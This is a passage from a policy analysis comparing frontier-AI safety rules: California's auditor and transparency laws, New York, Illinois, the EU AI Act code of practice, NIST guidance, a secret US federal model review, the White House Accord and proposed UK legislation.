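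California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. In September it passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may conduct an audit but don't require companies to get one, although having one can reduce a company's legal liability. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the mistaken impression that audits are now mandatory.

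Under AB 1405, auditors can't check their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They can't assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the same company in the past 12 months. The law as passed makes registration compulsory in January 2029, though Mondaq notes that Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

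These rules don't remove the most obvious conflict of interest, which is that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Financial auditors have the same conflict, but the law requires many companies to hire one, whereas an AI company that dislikes its evaluator can stop using evaluators.

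Newsom's experts proposed changing this on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its successors. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this limit as a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI systems doing AI research.

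Under these proposals, the state would no longer leave companies to choose their own standards. None of this is law yet, and the legislature isn't due to return until 7 December. Wiblin, who supports the plan, reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue it. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to the plan than Congress.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

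SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could help more than the higher fines, because its staff would have time to read what companies send and notice when something is missing.

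Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also included annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version dropped them. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits could return under the next governor.

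The EU asks for more than California does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the safety and security chapter of its code of practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
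|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What must they assess? | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by unsupervised models, and loss of control | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
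| Who sees the results? | The public gets summaries, and the state gets confidential ones about internal use | The EU's AI Office gets a detailed report, and the public may get a summary |
| When? | By the release of the model, and normally every three months for internal use | By the release of the model in the EU, with later updates |
| Who checks? | Nobody routinely | The AI Office, and independent evaluators unless an exception applies |
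| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with €50 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect a release decision. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will do so.

The code is also more specific about thresholds. METR quotes a measure that requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. A term like "significant help" would have to be tied to a test to meet this standard. The unreached tier means a developer always has a next warning level to watch for. But developers choose the tiers themselves, so a developer that wanted to avoid new safeguards could set the next tier far above the model's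 current capabilities.

Developers that sign the code also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they show that the model is similar to one already judged safe or they looked early and could not find qualified evaluators. The first exception is reasonable if the comparison is sound, though it relies on the same kind of argument as a relative capability assessment. The second could become common because qualified evaluators are scarce.

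California's SB 53 protects public access better than the European code does. European officials may receive a much fuller report than SB 53 requires, but the code asks for public summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An independent biologist checking a company's reasoning may therefore learn more from the less detailed Californian document.

### Official guidance on misuse

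The American standards agency NIST covers many of the same topics in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It sets seven objectives for developers: anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, make sure the risk is under control before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and be appropriately open about this work.

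The objectives in NIST's draft guidance make up an almost complete threat assessment for misuse, but they don't cover a model that acts on its own aims. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and released a second for comment in January 2025, adding more on chemical, biological and cyber risks. Following the guidance is voluntary.

State law can still give such guidance some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and then to follow those frameworks. A company that writes NIST's objectives into its framework would be legally bound by them in California. It's less clear whether a company has to mention a document that is still a draft.

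### The confidential federal review

The US government's main arrangement for testing frontier models is voluntary and mostly secret. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) drew up the framework for these reviews, and the White House finalised it by early August. In mid-September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say who had taken part.

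OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for government review and that the process was "productive". Astra is at OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, so the review could have been very informative, but the public doesn't know which tests the reviewers ran or whether they had any concerns.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A detailed description of how the government measures a model's hacking ability could help hostile states, and developers might train their models to pass the tests. Semafor adds that the review lets the government understand new cyber capabilities early, and that it would want to keep that knowledge private for both attack and defence. Its columnist doubts that officials have much to hide yet, because the science of evaluating models is so young.

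That last point also supports more openness. If the government's tests are immature, outside experts could help find their flaws. If a company says its model completed the review, customers may also assume that the government found it safe, even though the reviewers may have had no good way to tell.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified but wants the procedure to be public. She cites export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a review and kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the government could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, how long a review can last, the possible outcomes and how a developer can appeal. It could also report each year how many models it reviewed and what it decided. This information would be of almost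 no use to an attacker.

De Mooy's strongest argument is that secrecy gives officials too much discretion. The government used an export control order to keep Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days in the summer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted release. After this, developers may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review. The government also hasn't published how it chooses the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to models. Without published rules, people can't easily tell whether a decision was based on security or on politics or commercial favour.

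The government may also lack the staff to review models thoroughly. Its civilian centre for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The NSA has far more resources, but outsiders can't see how much it devotes to this work.

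Congress is considering more open arrangements, including the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a new draft of her FRONTIER Act. The draft would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and add self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covers, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

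### What the White House Accord promises

Trump has preferred to let companies police themselves. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but that no one can enforce it in court.

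The promise of an external auditor goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but the audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who only checks whether the right committees met could approve a company that tests its models badly. Access to full transcripts and test reports might let the auditor find the kinds of flaws METR found at Anthropic.

Companies could make the promise much stronger without waiting for Congress. If a large developer included the external auditor requirement in the framework it publishes under SB 53, it would have to comply or risk a fine in California. The same goes for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. A company that is serious about either promise should be willing to do this, since a $1 million fine is modest and the company can still change its framework later if it gives a reason.

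### What British legislators want

Britain has one of the world's strongest government testing institutes but no law requiring developers to cooperate with it. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that regulators can't test models before release or block those with unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The practices that the AI Security Institute promoted in October are also voluntary.

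In November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to change this in its report *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the report. Developers had told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

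The committee wants developers of high-risk systems to produce a safety assessment before release and have it independently scrutinised. Developers would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give outside evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

A new regulator would enforce these duties. It could require independent verification, pause risky training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already in use. The committee wants it separate from the AI Security Institute, which would supply technical evidence. The separation makes sense because the institute currently relies on developers' goodwill, and developers might share less with an organisation that could punish them. But a regulator without its own experts could depend on the institute for almost every judgement.

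The committee's most unusual demand is that ministers decide how much risk society should accept. Under SB 53, the developer decides, and under the EU code it sets its own criteria and justifies them to officials. Ministers have a better claim to decide because they answer to Parliament and don't profit from a release. Setting a numerical limit would be as hard for them as it is for developers, but even a rough one would give developers and their critics the same standard to argue about.

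The committee also wants special safeguards for models whose release can't be reversed, such as those with open weights, because the regulator's power to suspend a service wouldn't apply to copies people had already downloaded.

The government hasn't made these proposals law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for human control of AI, transparency from developers, oversight by independent experts, and measures to keep the technology away from malicious users. He wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027. The committee also wants Britain to negotiate internationally, but without delaying its own safeguards.

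### Which requests have become duties

Legislators have mostly written into law requests that leading companies were already meeting, at least partly. They have been slower to impose duties that would let an outsider overrule a developer.

| Request | Where it is now a duty | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California | Where to set its thresholds |
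| Report risk assessments by the time of release | California and the EU | How much detail the public gets |
| Assess the risks of internal use | California | Which methods to use and, within reason, how often to report |
| Explain redactions | California | What counts as a trade secret, unless someone challenges it |
| Use independent assessors | The EU, with exceptions, and Illinois from 2028 | In California, whether to use any |
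| Report serious incidents | California and the EU, and New York from 2027 | Whether an unclear case meets the definition |

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This is a small duty, but it addresses a real weakness, since even METR's report on four developers left some redactions unmarked. The developer must also keep the full version for five years, so it can't claim that it no longer has the original if the attorney general later sues.

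Many of the more demanding requests remain voluntary. American law doesn't require developers to report biological tests in the detail that STREAM recommends, publish results both with and without safeguards, or set in advance the scores that would cause concern. Nor does it require them to host embedded evaluators or respond publicly to each recommendation. The EU code includes some of these requests, but mostly for reports that only officials see.

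A developer can therefore meet all its current duties in California without an outside assessor, using a framework whose thresholds it chose and a summary of tests it designed. If the state adopts the November proposals, the developer will also need independent evidence. Otherwise, a state official who doubts a developer's summary will have little to compare it with unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong.
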